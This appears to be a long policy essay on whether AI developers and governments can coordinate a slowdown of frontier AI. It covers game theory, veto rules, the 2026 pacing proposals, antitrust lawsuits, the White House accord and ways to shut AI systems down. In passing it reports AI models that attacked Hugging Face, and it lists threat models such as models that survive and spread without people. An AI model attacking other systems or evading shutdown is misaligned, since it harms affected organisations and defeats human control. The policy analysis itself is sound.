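These invented numbers describe a stag hunt. Restraint is the better choice for a country that thinks the other side is more than two-thirds likely to hold back. If the payoff for racing alone were 5 instead of 3, it would exceed the payoff for mutual restraint, and racing would be better at any level of confidence. A government that expects to dominate safely after winning will value racing alone at 5. A government that expects the winner to lose control of its AI, or to provoke an attack before it finishes, may value it at 3 or less.

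Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, published by the law and security journal Just Security, argue that mutual restraint on frontier development is the rational choice for each country. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, starts from a prisoner's dilemma played once. Cooperation gives both countries the most economic growth in that game, but the equilibrium is for each to sabotage the other. Game theory alone doesn't settle whether restraint is rational, because the answer depends on how dangerous winning would be and whether the two governments choose once or many times.

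Even in a stag hunt, each side needs evidence that the other will cooperate. Wagman (2026) argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that a pact could work without trust if it had shared warning signs and enforceable brakes, since restraint is rational for one side only if it is confident that the other is constrained too. Martin and Kelly argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (2026) that countries can limit frontier development in ways that both the countries and independent auditors can verify.

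The number of countries also matters. Suppose the payoffs are the same, but restraint is the better choice only if every other country also holds back. A country that is 90% sure its one rival will comply has more than the two-thirds confidence it needs. With four rivals, and independent doubts about each, its confidence that all of them will comply is 0.9⁴, or about 66%, which is just below the threshold, so it should race. Adding a fifth country can therefore break an agreement even if that country does nothing suspicious.

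A country that is behind has a further reason to refuse a pause, because it may expect to lose if everyone's position is frozen. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, expects China to reject any deal that would keep it permanently in second place, and argues that the United States must be prepared to use "the threat of throttling" to encourage a mutual deal. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) points to the same difficulty on a small scale, since players who fell behind chose unsafe development more often. The accompanying analysis shows that a player who is always cautious loses to an opponent who plays unsafely once and safely ever after, because that opponent stays half a step ahead.

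### Honest mistakes

Even without rivalry, someone might still go ahead. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers people who care only about the common good but judge it imperfectly. Each can take some action alone, such as publishing the recipe for a dangerous virus. If the action is harmful, the group relies on every member to recognize the harm.

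Suppose that releasing a certain AI model would be a mistake, and that each developer able to release it wrongly goes ahead with probability *p*. The chance that at least one of *N* developers does so is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

If *p* is 5%, the chance is 5% with one developer, 23% with five and 64% with twenty. This can happen even if no developer is greedy or reckless, because the most optimistic one decides for everybody and is more likely to be badly wrong when there are more developers.

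The formula assumes that the developers make mistakes independently. In practice they hire from the same universities, read the same papers and run similar tests, so their mistakes probably overlap. If all twenty always erred together, the chance would stay at 5%. But the developers are also self-selected. Bostrom and colleagues point out that people who think an action is a bad idea may never acquire the means to take it. Someone convinced that frontier AI is too dangerous is unlikely to have built one of the twenty companies.

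Bostrom and colleagues propose that people in this position become less willing to act alone, in one of three ways. First, they can share their evidence and reasoning before deciding. Second, they can ask what they would believe if they turned out to be the most optimistic person in the group, and raise their standard for acting to match. In one worked example, the estimated benefit that justifies acting rises to 0.54 times the typical error with two people and 1 times the typical error with four. Third, they can keep their own opinion but defer to the law, a majority vote or a single appointed person when they act. In the calculations, a majority vote did nearly as well as perfect knowledge.

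Scientists have coordinated a pause at least once. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they could discuss its safety. The moratorium held until a conference at Asilomar, California, in February 1975, where scientists agreed on guidelines for resuming the work. However, they faced no commercial race like today's and could mostly rely on one another's professional standards.

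National law is only a partial solution. Each country can forbid its own developers from going ahead alone, but then the country least worried about the risk becomes the one that allows it. A majority vote among countries has a similar weakness, because a country might vote while intending to continue whatever the result.

Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse*, accepts the theory but thinks existing institutions usually deal with the problem. A chemist can put forward a promising drug with possible side effects because later trials exist to catch them. He makes exceptions for rare disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, and says future AI fits all three.

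*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that history doesn't clearly favour conformity, as Bostrom and colleagues concede. They cite Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most of his colleagues with access would presumably have opposed it. An engineer who exposed a hidden loyalty in a military AI would also be acting alone, against the wishes of an employer and perhaps a government. A society that stamped out unilateral action would lose some of its protection against capture. But it could protect people who refuse orders or report wrongdoing and still forbid any company to train a dangerous model alone, since a whistleblower doesn't need the power to train one.

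### A veto on going ahead and a veto on stopping

A veto lets one party block a decision that the others want, and its effect on a pause depends on which decision it blocks. If the next training run needs everyone's approval, any one party can stop it, but if a halt needs everyone's approval, any one party can keep the training going. Bostrom and colleagues treat these as opposite versions of the same problem, in which the most optimistic member decides when anyone can start something and the most pessimistic decides when anyone can block it. Their example of blocking is the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution.

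To illustrate how much the two rules differ, suppose that each holder independently has a 60% chance of recognising a real danger and a 10% chance of raising a false alarm.

| Holders | Real danger: halt if any one objects | Real danger: halt only if all agree | False alarm: halt if any one objects | False alarm: halt only if all agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 94% | 22% | 27% | 0.1% |
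| 5 | 99% | 8% | 41% | 0.001% |

Adding actors makes a halt almost certain if any one of them can stop a training run, and very unlikely if all of them must agree to stop it. So only some kinds of dispersal prevent a pause. Five governments that each had to approve a training run would be very good at stopping it, but they would also stop many harmless runs, and any of them could withhold approval to hurt a competitor or extract a favour.

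When many developers can build advanced AI, each can in effect veto a pause, even if no rule gives it a vote. Moonshot, a Chinese developer, has no formal say in whether American companies pause, but it can defeat their pause by continuing to train. American companies can defeat a Chinese pause in the same way. A developer can do this without announcing it, and others may not find out for months.

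This power matters more the closer the developer is to the frontier. By Raschka's figures, if the leaders had stopped in early December 2026 and Moonshot had kept up its recent pace, it would have caught up in about three months. The leaders could have paused for most of that time without losing first place. A two-year pause would have needed Moonshot's cooperation or a way to make it stop.

Somebody has to control a thing that every developer needs in order to turn a veto on stopping into a veto on going ahead. A regulator can do this within one country if companies need its approval before training, as in Belfield's proposal. A supplier of scarce chips might do it across several countries by refusing to sell. The advantage is that nothing dangerous happens when the parties can't agree. The disadvantage is that if every party must consent before training resumes, one of them can make a temporary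 pause permanent after the emergency is over, so the others may refuse to start a pause without an end date.

### What agreement costs

In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), a founding work in the economic study of politics, James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock distinguished two costs of any rule for making collective decisions. External costs fall on people who have to live with decisions they opposed. These costs shrink as a rule requires more consent, and disappear under unanimity, because anyone can block a decision that would hurt them. Decision costs are the time and effort people spend reaching agreement. These rise as a rule requires more consent, most steeply near unanimity, where each remaining person can hold out for a better bargain. The best rule minimizes the total of the two, and differs from one kind of decision to another.

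This account covers the concerns of both camps in the AI dispute. For people who fear capture, the external cost of letting a few people decide how to use powerful AI could be the loss of self-government, so they have good reason to demand wide consent, even if it takes months. For people who fear an accident, the decision cost of a halt includes all the danger that builds up while the holders bargain. Delay is seldom so harmful in ordinary politics. After a parliament argues about a tax for six months, the tax problem is roughly the same, but AI developers may have trained two more generations of models in that time.

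A mistaken pause is also easier to reverse than a mistaken use of force. If a pause turns out to be unnecessary, developers can restart and customers will have lost some time, whereas changing the vote cannot undo a coup or a catastrophe. This favours requiring less consent for a short pause than for most uses of AI, although how many votes a stop order should need is a separate question. The argument is weaker for longer pauses, which could delay medicine that would have saved lives and could give a government lasting control over an industry.

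In *Veto Players* (2002), the political scientist George Tsebelis explained why the number of decision-makers alone doesn't determine how hard it is to change a policy. He defined a veto player as a person or body that must agree before the existing policy can change. Change becomes harder as the veto players' preferences move further apart. Adding a veto player makes no difference if the existing ones would already block everything it would block.

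Three hypothetical developers are deciding how fast AI capabilities should grow, on a scale where 100 is the present speed. Their ideal speeds are 40, 60 and 90, and each will accept any speed that is closer to its ideal than 100 is. The first will accept almost any slowdown, and the second will accept any speed above 20. The third will accept only speeds above 80, so the three can't agree on a speed of 80 or lower. Adding a fourth developer whose ideal speed is 70 would not change that limit, because it would accept anything above 40, but adding one that is happy with the present speed would make any slowdown impossible.

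The most reluctant party therefore matters more than the number of parties. Persuading the third developer to accept an ideal speed of 60 would allow a speed just above 20, while removing the first two developers would achieve nothing. Five American companies that want much the same thing, and that one government can bind, may amount to a single veto player. China could then be a harder obstacle than all five. Fudenberg and Koh recount that the heads of several American AI companies backed pacing in September 2026, but this support did not remove the obstacle of China.

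In Tsebelis's theory, an existing policy stays in place unless the actors agree to change it. The existing policy on AI is to let developers continue, so without an agreement, models keep improving under the same rules.

### The Polish veto

The Sejm, the parliament of the Polish–Lithuanian Commonwealth, gave each member this kind of power. All noblemen were equal in principle, and the deputies believed that overriding even one region violated that equality. From the middle of the seventeenth century, a single deputy could call out "Nie pozwalam!" ("I do not allow!"), end the session and cancel every law it had passed. This right became known as the *liberum veto*, or free veto.

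The practice gradually became more disruptive. For a long time, colleagues persuaded or intimidated most objectors into giving way. In 1652 Władysław Siciński refused to extend the session past its legal time limit, which set a dangerous precedent. In 1669 a deputy broke up a whole session before it had finished its work, and in 1688 a session collapsed before proceedings began. Of about 150 Sejms between 1573 and 1763, 53 passed no laws, and the historian Jacek Jędruch attributes 32 of those failures to the *liberum veto*. Russia and Prussia learned to bribe deputies to block reforms that would have strengthened the Commonwealth.

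The veto restrained the king while monarchs elsewhere in Europe were gathering absolute power, a purpose that supporters of dispersing control over AI would recognise. Some scholars credit it with helping to protect the rule of law and religious tolerance. But it did this by making the state unable to act, while the Commonwealth's neighbours still could.

Reformers first got around the *liberum veto* by holding "confederated" Sejms, at which it did not apply, and in the 1760s they introduced majority voting on most economic and tax matters. The constitution of 3 May 1791 abolished the veto and made majority rule the general principle, but the change came too late to save the state. In 1793 another Sejm, under pressure from Russia and Prussia, undid the constitution and accepted the loss of more territory. Two years later the state's neighbours divided what remained.

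The comparison with AI is strongest for bribery. A state that wanted a pause to fail would only need to supply one developer with chips, money or a safe place to work. The comparison also shows that a safeguard against a strong ruler can leave a country exposed to outsiders.

The comparison with the Polish *liberum veto* fails because a deputy's power to block a law came from a rule, whereas an AI developer can defeat a pause by running its chips. The other deputies accepted that rule and could end the veto by changing it, which required a new constitution. A majority vote among developers or governments would remove a formal veto, but it would not stop a training run in a country that ignored the result. Ending a developer's power to continue requires its consent or control of its compute. A deputy's objection also wiped out the whole session at once, whereas a developer far behind the frontier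 may take months or years to undermine a pause.

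## What happened when AI companies tried to agree on a slowdown in 2026

In the autumn of 2026, the heads of several rival AI companies said publicly that they wanted to develop AI more slowly. No company controlled another, and no law set their pace. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms in this position can restrain themselves if each can see what the other is doing and expects it to hold back. But each of the real companies had several rivals, the president opposed a slowdown, and competition laws made agreements between rivals legally risky.

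### Amodei's three steps

Employees raised the idea first, when more than 1,200 people at leading AI labs published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" on 28 July. Fortune (2026) reported that they asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development, in case that became necessary. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta also signed the statement. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said the company had to pause its own model training because its models had attacked Hugging Face, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

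On 12 September Amodei published a plan of his own, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He was worried that AI had begun to speed up the development of the next generation, and that an attack like the one on Hugging Face could be catastrophic if the models were more capable. He wanted companies to take enough time to make their models safe, and outsiders to confirm that they had, but he did not want training to stop.

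In Gan's model, going slower helps only if researchers learn something in the meantime. Amodei wrote that the models of 2023 were too weak to deceive people or carry out cyberattacks to any serious extent, so researchers could have learned little about those dangers by studying them. But he thinks current models are worth studying, and that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

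The plan has three steps, and each needs the consent of more parties than the one before. A company can take the first step alone, by admitting embedded evaluators. These are people from outside organisations, such as the testing group METR, who work inside the company with much the same access as its employees. They check whether it keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. Anthropic committed to this step immediately, regardless of what its rivals did.

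What Amodei calls democratic coordination would require the frontier companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. They would need help from their governments, because some of this coordination could be illegal. Global coordination would also require the United States and other democracies to reach an understanding with authoritarian governments and find a way to verify it.

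Embedded evaluators could help rivals trust one another, since a company is more likely to hold back if it would find out that a competitor had sped up. But the evaluators would have to publish what they saw, or at least warn the other companies, and they can't punish anyone. Amodei compared them to the supervisors regulators place inside banks. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, replied that bank supervisors have an effect because the government can impose serious penalties on a bank, and no comparable penalties back up voluntary evaluators.

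The size of the democracies' lead limits how much time they could gain without China. Suppose that Chinese developers are *L* months behind and keep their present speed, while the leaders slow to a fraction *f* of theirs. The followers catch up after

*L*/(1 − *f*)

months. By then the leaders have fallen exactly *L* months behind their original schedule, whatever *f* is. If the lag is three months, leaders who stop completely gain three months. Leaders who go at half speed keep their lead for six months, but they also gain only three.

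American companies could not gain the year or two that Amodei wanted without losing their lead, which Raschka puts at about three months and Ahmed at up to nine, unless Chinese developers slowed down too. This assumes that Chinese progress doesn't depend on American progress. If Chinese developers advance partly by copying American models, an American slowdown would slow them as well, and everyone would gain more time. Tighter export controls on chips could have the same effect.

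### Who agreed and who refused

Altman agreed in a post the same day and promised to give independent evaluators the same kind of access at OpenAI. *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026) reproduces his post. *Divisions emerge in the tech industry over calls for a coordinated AI slowdown* (Huamani, 2026) collected the other reactions. Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, wrote, "Dario is right." Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was correct but the details needed work. Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, liked the idea of evaluators and "deliberate pacing" but did not want a handful of companies to control the effort.

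Mark Zuckerberg of Meta rejected a coordinated slowdown. He argued that each lab already has the responsibility and incentive to train its models safely, and can go as slowly as it needs to. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that market forces were enough and no new laws were needed.

The supporters had agreed that AI progress should slow down but not by how much, which is much harder to agree on. Altman said that progress would remain rapid but should be slower than it otherwise could be, a description that fits almost any speed. If the companies had begun to negotiate a specific speed, Zuckerberg's refusal would probably have mattered more than another endorsement because, as Tsebelis argued, the most reluctant party sets the limit. Huang's opposition mattered because Nvidia was the chip supplier best placed to enforce a slowdown.

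In an interview that summer, Musk had suggested that rival AI companies should have a week or two to review each other's new models, because they understand the technology better than officials do and have an incentive to keep each other honest. A single merged project would have no competitors to review its models.

*Dario Is Right* (Grech, 2026) recounts that President Trump rejected pacing as a gift to China and, on 14 September, called the premise a "sick conspiracy". The June order had shown that the US government can stop an American company within hours, but in September the government would not help the companies slow down. This makes the episode a poor test of whether dispersal alone prevents restraint. The government could have bound all the American companies, so Trump's unwillingness to use that power mattered more than any one company's refusal would have.

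### How competition law obstructs a joint slowdown

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US competition law, helps keep economic power dispersed by forbidding agreements between businesses that unreasonably restrain trade. Companies that can agree on how fast to improve their products can behave like a monopoly without merging. Cotton-Barratt feared this kind of collusion among a small number of AI projects. But a slowdown for safety involves the same act as a cartel, because rivals agree to hold back better products than they now sell.

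US courts condemn some agreements, such as price-fixing, without asking about the motive. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing an agreement's harms to competition against its benefits to competition. Safety does not fit easily into that comparison. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that engineers who undercut one another would design dangerous structures. The Supreme Court answered that companies cannot justify an agreement by claiming that competition itself is harmful. An AI company makes a similar claim when it says that competition makes AI dangerous.

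In *Antitrust and AI's Threat to Humanity*, the antitrust scholar Herbert Hovenkamp (2026) expects a bare private agreement to restrain innovation to fail, though he allows that a powerful enough threat might persuade the courts. He doesn't trust the companies to pick the right speed because he thinks they would choose the most profitable level of innovation, which would almost certainly be much lower than the best level for society.

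In 1969 the Justice Department accused American carmakers of agreeing not to compete in developing pollution controls, and they settled without a trial. The case is a reason for his suspicion, because an agreement to innovate more slowly can also delay safety equipment. AI companies would have to limit capabilities while still competing on safeguards, and it is not always obvious which of the two a piece of research will improve.

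Hovenkamp prefers a standard-setting organisation, of which the United States has about 600. Its members could write safety requirements for AI and agree not to deploy products the organisation has found unsafe. Courts nearly always accept a reasonable process of this kind. In *Eliason*, a case about safety standards for commercial refrigerators, the court said a challenger had to show discrimination in favour of competitors or conduct that was "manifestly anticompetitive and unreasonable".

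Members of standards bodies have also used them to shut out competitors. Makers of steel electrical conduit once organised a vote within the National Fire Protection Association to keep plastic conduit out of its building code, regardless of its merits. Large AI companies could similarly exclude small ones, or developers of open-weight models, by writing requirements that only a large company can meet. A standard also slows a company down only when its model fails to meet it, whereas Amodei asked for a general limit on speed.

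### The waiver and the lawsuit

Amodei wrote that companies would need a narrow antitrust waiver for certain safety conversations. Two days later Altman said OpenAI would not wait for one. The next day his policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

On 18 September, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI in a federal court in California. Their case relies on this sequence of statements, according to Stan (2026) in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*. They argue that Amodei's request for a waiver shows the companies knew they were coordinating, and that the decision to go ahead without one shows intent. They say the slowdown would make their paid subscriptions less valuable, according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*.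 They don't claim that the safety concerns are fake. They want an injunction and damages of three times their losses.

The plaintiffs rely on the companies' public announcements, not on leaked emails or secret witnesses. They say the agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". A court may decide that executives who share an opinion have not made an agreement. But because the suit uses public announcements as evidence, it could discourage the openness that helps rivals restrain themselves, even if it fails. Meta, whose chief executive had refused to take part, was not a defendant.

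Fear of such suits can deter even lawful cooperation. Ten months before the lawsuit, Felstead (2025) warned in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that this fear might keep companies from, for example, testing safety jointly, sharing information or pooling resources. Lawfare contributors have suggested that Congress create a safe harbour for safety work, or copy the antitrust exemption that already lets companies share information about cyber threats.

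Officials and many critics of the industry were unsympathetic. Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces antitrust law, doubted that companies were sincere in asking for regulation and antitrust exemptions at the same time, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. The companies also asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption to cover a coordinated slowdown, which the Trump administration dismissed as "moat-digging", an attempt to keep competitors out, as Law360 reported in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. In The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026), the law professor Zephyr Teachout objected that AI companies were responding to dangers they had created by asking for immunity from the laws against collusion.

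Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse and propose a way to structure safety talks until Washington provides leadership. The antitrust lawyer Evan Miller is less hostile to the companies but also doubts that they need an exemption. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that several existing legal routes give the companies more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

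Most of the antitrust experts polled in November by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, agreed that Congress should not create an antitrust exemption. Many said in *AI & Antitrust* (2026) that the existing rule of reason could handle legitimate cooperation, but that guidance would help. A company can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department intends to challenge the company's plan. One expert noted that industries have often used safety as an excuse for anticompetitive standards. Another wanted the government to regulate frontier AI directly, arguing that developers had shown they would not put safety first. The Chamber published selected anonymous answers without a count, so the poll is better evidence of the experts' arguments than of how many experts hold them.

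In a business review letter, the Justice Department tells companies what it plans to do, but the letter doesn't stop customers from suing, as they did in the September case. A company that wanted complete protection before discussing a speed limit with its rivals would still need a statute.

The government could also avoid the problem by setting the limit itself. Companies that obey a legal limit have not made an agreement with one another, so competition law obstructs a slowdown that companies arrange privately much more than one that a legislature imposes. People who worry about capture have reason to welcome this, since a cartel able to set the pace of AI for everyone would be very powerful and would not be accountable to voters. But when the government doesn't want to act, the companies can't easily act in its place.

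### The White House accord and the hotline with China

On 29 September Trump and leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the president's new name for AI. The signatories were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of controls that companies training and deploying frontier models should have:

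- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and behaviour during training and use, and keep it from hacking into other systems;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator who checks them again;
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure that someone fixes the problems.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. They accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn these measures into law.

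Zuckerberg and Huang, who had opposed a coordinated slowdown two weeks earlier, could sign the accord because it did not require them to slow down. A company can meet all four requirements while training new models as fast as its chips allow. The accord brought in more companies than Amodei's plan had, but it left out the part of the plan they disagreed on.

The agreement also has no means of enforcement and created no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding". Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei called it only "a start", while David Sacks, an AI adviser to Trump, said the companies were now accepting responsibility for safety. On the day of the signing, OpenAI announced a range of products designed to make AI more persistent and independent, and Altman said the company would delay selling its shares to the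 public until it could "make confident safety decisions".

The president's approval also does not protect the regular meetings from competition law. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co.* (1940), oil companies argued that federal officials had known about and gone along with their scheme to support petrol prices. The Supreme Court said that such approval gave them no immunity, because Congress had not authorised it. Executives who used a meeting under the accord to agree on how fast to train their models would take a similar risk.

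The accord doesn't bind any Chinese company, even morally. Contact with China came separately, when Trump hosted a Chinese state visit in September and the White House took steps to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, applauded this, which is the closest thing to progress on his plan for global coordination. A hotline is fairly easy to agree on because neither government gives anything up. It lets each warn the other about an incident but doesn't oblige anyone to stop a training run. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963 but didn't agree to limit their long-range nuclear missiles until 1972.

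Amodei wants the United States to seek cooperation with China while keeping its export controls on chips. The controls would protect the lead that makes it safer for American companies to slow down, but they also give China a reason to refuse to cooperate. As Salib argued, China is unlikely to accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place.

### What had changed by the end of November

In his second essay, published on 30 November, Amodei proposed a US law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing of frontier AI development as a whole. He still called a complete pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because he thinks companies can build it safely.

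In September, Amodei wanted companies to coordinate with government support, but by November he was asking for a law to bind them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes his view that a federal law should usually set a minimum that states can exceed, and that companies obeying it should still be liable for harm they cause through carelessness. Such a law would centralize the power to slow companies down without giving one office sole control over safety.

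Mowshowitz agrees with both points but thinks Anthropic's safety standards are far too low. He also objects that when a company races to build the best AI in order to set a good example, it encourages its rivals both to be careful and to race.

By the start of December, the companies had done much less together than they had promised or proposed:

| Measure | State at the start of December 2026 | Cost to a company that drops out |
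|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators at Anthropic | Begun | Loss of reputation |
| Embedded evaluators at OpenAI | Promised on 12 September | Loss of reputation |
| Controls, audits and board oversight at six companies | Promised in the accord | Loss of reputation |
| Regular meetings on safety standards | Promised in the accord | Loss of reputation |
| US–China incident hotline | Steps taken by the White House | Does not apply to companies |
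| Antitrust waiver | Requested | Does not apply |
| Common limit on the speed of progress | Only proposed | None yet |
| US law on pacing | Only proposed | None yet |
| Agreement with China on speed | Only proposed | None yet |

The measures that made the most progress were those that one company could adopt alone or that let every signatory continue at its own speed, as the models of veto players would predict. A common speed limit made no progress, because it needed the agreement of the companies, some of which had refused, and probably of a hostile government.

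Three months is too short to show that the effort will never lead to a slowdown. Scientists took longer to get from the recombinant DNA moratorium to the Asilomar conference, and legislatures usually take even longer to act. Outsiders also can't easily tell whether any company has slowed down a little, because nobody can observe how fast it would otherwise have gone. A company that released a powerful model in November might have held it back for weeks to test it or rushed to release it.

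The episode can't show what would have happened with fewer companies, either. Two firms might have reached an agreement more easily than five, but they would have faced the same president and the same Sherman Act. A single merged company would have needed only its own leaders' consent to slow down, not an antitrust waiver. That would have made a slowdown more likely if Amodei had run the company and less likely if Zuckerberg had.

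### Slowing down without everyone's agreement

If the companies cannot all agree, one or a few could still stop. Anthropic has doubted that this would achieve much. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Downes, 2026), a commentary on Amodei's first essay, reports the company's argument that a pause by one lab would change which lab was ahead without creating the wider public deliberation that is missing.

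The calculation about China's lag also applies to companies. If the developers who stay out of a pause keep working at their usual speed, it delays the frontier by at most however far the most advanced of them is behind. A leading company that stops alone when its closest rival is three weeks behind delays the frontier by three weeks. If its closest rivals also stop, the delay lasts until the next developer catches up.

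A company that stops alone does remove the danger from its own work. If each of five companies independently had a 5% chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster would be 23%. If one company stopped and the others carried on as before, that chance would fall to 19%. It would fall further if the others slowed down a little in response, as they do in Gan's model.

The blogger Scott Alexander, in *Against SURA*, argued for trying a global pause first, and then a joint pause by safety-minded companies while they hold a lead. The safety researcher Geoffrey Irving proposed a conditional unilateral pause, which one company could commit to by itself. The argument was still going on when Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, replied on 28 November. These proposals need very different numbers of parties to agree:

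| Proposal | Who must agree | What happens if one refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Global pause | Every developer near the frontier, or a government that can bind it | The pause lasts until the refuser catches up |
| Joint pause by safety-minded companies | The companies that share the lead | If the refuser is one of the leaders, most of the lead disappears; if it is far behind, the pause can still gain some time |
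| Unilateral pause that depends on rivals stopping | The company and the rivals named in its condition | The condition fails and the company continues |
| Unilateral pause that depends on danger | One company | A rival's refusal does not cancel the pause, but the rival may take the lead |

A joint pause looks like the best compromise in this table because it doesn't need China's consent, but it works only while its members are ahead of everyone else. They would have to decide in advance what to do when their lead ran out. If they restarted at full speed, what they learned during the pause would have to make up for the lost lead. The companies most willing to pause may not be the ones in front. The subscribers are already suing over an alleged slowdown, and an explicit agreement to stop together would go further than that.

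One leading company has already published a conditional promise, which Lawfare quotes as an expectation that it would slow down or temporarily pause if other developers "at or near the frontier" verifiably did the same. This protects the company from being the only one to stop. But if every company makes the same promise, they can all wait for one another indefinitely, and if the condition covers every developer near the frontier, Meta or Moonshot could cancel the pause by continuing. A company could keep a single refusal from blocking its pause by promising to stop once, say, three of its four closest rivals had stopped.

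In his second essay, Amodei set a different condition, writing that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe it could not build AI safely. Anthropic can keep that promise without anyone else's consent, but it decides for itself when the condition applies, and a company that has spent years building AI is likely to be among the more optimistic judges of whether it can do so safely. OpenAI's pause in July shows that a company can stop its own training without waiting for its competitors, though by then its models had already attacked another company.

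## Which AI systems can still be switched off

OpenAI could pause its own training in July because it held the weights and decided what its chips ran. A developer that has published its weights can't stop other people from running their copies, and a government can't switch off chips it doesn't know about. Whether anyone can still stop an AI system therefore depends on where the models and chips have gone, as well as on who agrees to stop.

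### What a shutdown acts on

A shutdown can mean blocking the accounts and passwords that people and other software use to reach a model, deleting its weights, turning off the chips that run it, or cutting off the supply of new chips.

| Target | Who can act | What stops | What carries on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | The operator, or the owner of a system the AI uses | One user, one AI agent or every customer | Copies that other operators run |
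| Weights | Whoever holds a copy | That copy, if the holder deletes it | Every other copy |
| Chips and data centres | Their owner, or the state they stand in | Every model running there | The same model elsewhere |
| Supply of new chips | Chipmakers and the governments over them | Growth in the number of chips | Chips already sold |

Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* points out that no single switch can turn off the strongest AI systems, because they run across many machines. Some companies are instead building tools that cut off access. MuleSoft, owned by the software company Salesforce, has developed an "Agent Kill Switch" that can halt one request, one AI agent or a whole company's account, and blocks the credentials the agent needs. Cutting off access is quick and easy to undo, as Fable 5's return showed, but it doesn't stop copies that someone else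 is running.

A developer can't prove that it has deleted a model's weights. Training puts copies of the weights on many chips and saves more copies along the way, and the developer could secretly keep one. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem. A rival government that can't confirm the deletion has to plan as if the model still exists.

Chips are easier to control than files because large data centres are hard to hide, suppliers can refuse to sell chips, inspectors can count them, and few factories make them. *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (2026) repeats these usual reasons, although it proposes a way around that control.

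### A plan for stopping AI development, and fifteen ways to lose it

Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that wants a global halt to frontier AI. He asks what governments would need if they decided to stop AI development. In his plan, they would ban training runs above a compute threshold and gather all large groups of AI chips into monitored data centres. They would track new chips from the factory so that none went elsewhere. They would also restrict research that could defeat the threshold, and let other countries check that they were complying.

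People could keep using existing models as long as none was "catastrophically dangerous". Barnett uses this term for a model that could cause a catastrophe, substantially help someone build a model that could, or be modified to do either.

The plan concentrates on training because it takes far more hardware than running a model. Barnett writes that a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train, but only a few to run. Even Kimi K3 runs on 16 chips, so 100,000 similar chips could run 6,250 copies of it. The weights are also easy to move because they fit on an ordinary hard drive. Inspectors therefore have to watch a limited number of very large sites to prevent training, but may have to find every pair of servers to prevent use.

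New chips are the easiest to track because a small number of factories make virtually all high-end AI chips, and those factories rely on a handful of suppliers for high-bandwidth memory and for the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the circuits. New ways of manufacturing semiconductors have taken decades to mature, so this concentration will probably last for some time. Chips that companies have already sold, or that smugglers have moved without records, are much harder to track.

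Barnett lists fifteen developments that could take the option of restraint away, and rates how hard it would be to reverse each of them:

| Rating | Developments |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible to reverse | Continued algorithmic progress; new kinds of AI, or gains from running models for longer; development of a catastrophically dangerous model; release of such a model; release of a model that can survive and spread without people |
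| Difficult | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new chips; distributed training; failure of limits on research; society's dependence on AI and support for it; geopolitical changes |
| Reversible | Ways to defeat the monitoring of chips; political influence of AI companies; states' refusal of inspections; lack of deterrence |

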